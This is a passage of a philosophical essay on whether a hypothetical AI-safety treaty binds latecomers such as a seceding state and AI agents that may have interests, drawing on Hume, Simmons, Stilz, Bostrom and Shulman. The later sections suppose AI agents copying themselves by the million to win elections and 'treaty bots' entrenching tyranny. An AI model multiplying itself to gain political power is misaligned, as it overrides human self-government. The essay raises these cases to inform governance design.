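| Agents that nobody deletes, number doubling every year | Never | 1 year |
| Constant number, with a random 10% replaced each month | About 7 months | About 7 months |

If only deaths counted, the founders in the third row could bind everyone forever, even though after ten years they would make up less than one in a thousand of that group. Counting latecomers seems closer to Jefferson's concern, which was whether the people living under a rule had chosen it.

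Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could be replaced quickly. An operator can delete one and immediately run the newest edition instead, so economic pressure may produce many short lives. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, 19 years of thought takes about a week, so no single calendar term would suit both humans and agents.

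Hume also imagined generations that replaced one another all at once, like silkworms, and thought each could choose a new government. Because human generations overlap, he concluded that the young should mostly follow the established constitution. When a company retires one model and releases another on the same day, the change is close to the one Hume imagined. But the new agents would still share the world with people and older agents who rely on the treaty, which is a reason not to start the treaty over with each release.

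### New states

State B can also object that its people have a right of self-determination. Tacit consent is hardest to claim for them because they have just rejected their former government and may want to reject its promises too. The clean slate rule protects a similar freedom for former colonies.

Customary law binds new states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes, following Hart, that consent does not explain why. The objection to binding latecomers therefore cannot be that a new state owes only what it has chosen. Judge Weeramantry thought that a new state gains by belonging to a system that everyone accepts, and cited a Red Cross letter reporting that no state had ever claimed release from the Geneva Conventions. However, those conventions protect people in war rather than restrict an industry.

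Simmons offers a harder case, in which one democracy conquers another and gives its new citizens full rights. If just institutions were enough to create a duty to obey, the conquered people would have that duty immediately, which Simmons finds absurd. State B could say the treaty's institutions claim authority over it in the same way.

The comparison is fair for the court and the budget, because outsiders would use them to judge State B and take its money. It is less convincing for the training limit, because other peoples also have a right of self-determination, and a dangerous model built in State B could take away their control over their future. State B therefore has a good case for renegotiating clauses 3 and 4 but a poor one for ignoring clause 1.

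### Agents that may have interests

If Agent C has no interests, the treaty cannot be unfair to it. But people, such as an operator whose business depends on C, may still object that the treaty is unfair to them.

It is an open question whether some AI agents have interests. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) thought it was not obvious whether AI systems of the time, or those soon to follow, were conscious to some degree. They also proposed that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. If so, C's interests would not count for less merely because another AI built it in year 40.

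Tacit consent is even less convincing for C than for Hume's passenger. C could leave the treaty's territory only by copying itself to State A, and the parties would probably forbid that. Hume observed that a ruler who bans emigration removes the choice that tacit consent depends on.

The principle of fair play can bind a latecomer only if the latecomer benefits. An agent that owns nothing and that its operator can delete at any time may gain very little from a safer world. Natural duty is a more promising basis, since it applies to anyone who can understand and act on moral reasons, but it does not let the parties impose whatever burden they like. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. Developers could preserve a copy of a restricted system and compensate it later, when it is safe to do so.

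### An agent designed to agree

A developer might avoid the whole problem by building C to agree. Asked whether it accepts the treaty, C says yes and means it.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to produce that respect. They see two differences for digital minds. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but a programmer has to choose some preferences for an AI system. An engineered preference might also conflict with a child's deeper wishes, while a digital mind could be more unified.

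These are good reasons to think a developer may build an agent that follows the treaty, but they do not show that the agent's agreement makes the treaty fair. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. *Digital Minds* raises the possibility that creating sophisticated conscious beings merely to serve humans would be a moral tragedy, even if they consent enthusiastically.

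Consent is useful evidence about an arrangement when whoever gives it could have refused a bad one. The parties could test this by showing C a worse treaty, such as one that deletes every agent after a day's work for no good reason. If C accepts that too, its acceptance of the real treaty is no evidence that the terms are fair. If the parties counted built-in consent, they would also have to count built-in refusal, and State A could then exempt any agent by designing it to refuse.

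Developers could instead train agents to comply with the treaty without training them to approve of it. Such an agent would refuse an unlicensed run while telling its operator that the limit was foolish. This matters for people too, because governments will probably ask agents whether to change the treaty. If developers had trained every agent to approve of it, governments would not hear the case against it from them.

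### Giving latecomers a voice

Some defenders of natural duty hold that having a say in the rules is part of what justifies obedience. Anna Stilz argues that a law obliges everyone only if it gives them equal rights, considers their interests equally, and gives everyone it coerces a voice in the lawmaking procedure. On that view, the parties cannot claim that latecomers have a duty to support the treaty while denying them any way to change it.

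| Method | State B | People born later in a party | Agents that may have interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accession on equal terms | Gives it the same rights and vote as a founder | No help, since their state has already joined | No help |
| Periodic review | A chance to reopen the terms once it has joined | A chance in each generation, through their government | Only if somebody speaks for them |
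| Amendment | One vote among 191 | Through their government at any time | Only if somebody speaks for them |
| Representation | Comes with membership | An official could speak for people not yet born | An advocate at first, perhaps votes later |

The treaty should at least let State B join on equal terms, but others will have written those terms. Amendment helps more if a majority can change them. If every change needs unanimity, State B can block a new rule but cannot remove an old one, which favours whoever wrote the first text. Periodic review reopens the terms even when the founders would rather not discuss them, though it may also produce the factions that Madison feared.

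An advocate could present the agents' case before anyone decides whether they should vote. Nobody could easily check whether the advocate represents them well, especially if a developer pays the advocate or trained the agents. Still, an advocate without a vote would do limited damage if the agents turned out to have no interests, and the parties could abolish the post more easily than they could take votes away from millions of agents.

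Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them. They also expect that "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce permanent agreements, could preserve tyranny as effectively as they could preserve minority rights. The drafters should therefore settle how latecomers can change the treaty before machines start enforcing it.

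### A million copies, a million votes

Unlike a new citizen, an AI agent with a vote could copy itself to gain more votes. In a country with five million human voters, it could make six million copies and win every election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

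Shulman and Bostrom defend such changes by asking what people would do if humans had the same ability. If anyone could spawn exact duplicates, countries would presumably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A rule that people would accept for themselves need not discriminate against digital minds. Their proposals include these:

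- **Shared votes.** The creator shares its voting power with its copies. An agent that makes 999,999 copies leaves each of the million with a millionth of a vote, so copying gains it nothing.
- **Quotas.** An authority issues a limited number of permits to reproduce.
- **Bonds.** A creator first deposits enough money to meet the needs of the minds it creates.

In later work, Bostrom and Shulman add that a state might limit the political power of copies made illegally, to reduce the incentive to make them.

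A bond protects new minds from neglect, but a rich company could still pay for millions of them and win an election with their votes. A quota does not depend on wealth, but enforcing it requires inspectors who can look inside private computers. Limiting the votes of illegal copies penalises minds that did not choose how they were made.

Shared votes deal most directly with exact copies, though copies can change. After twenty years of separate experience, two copies might disagree about everything and still share one vote. An agent could also avoid the rule by building a slightly different successor instead of a copy, and a company could train a million varied agents that all supported the company. The rule would have to cover anyone who creates voters and give a copy a larger share of the vote as it became independent.

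The example treaty has some protection while only states vote, because a million copies of an AI agent in one party can change at most that party's vote. But a state can also gain votes through other states it controls. The Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus in 1945, which gave it three votes in the General Assembly. A party to the example treaty could do the same by splitting into ten obedient states. Making State B share its parent's vote would prevent this but would also deny State B membership on equal terms. The parties could instead ask whether a new member makes its own decisions. State B, which left its parent against that government's wishes, would have a strong claim to a full vote.
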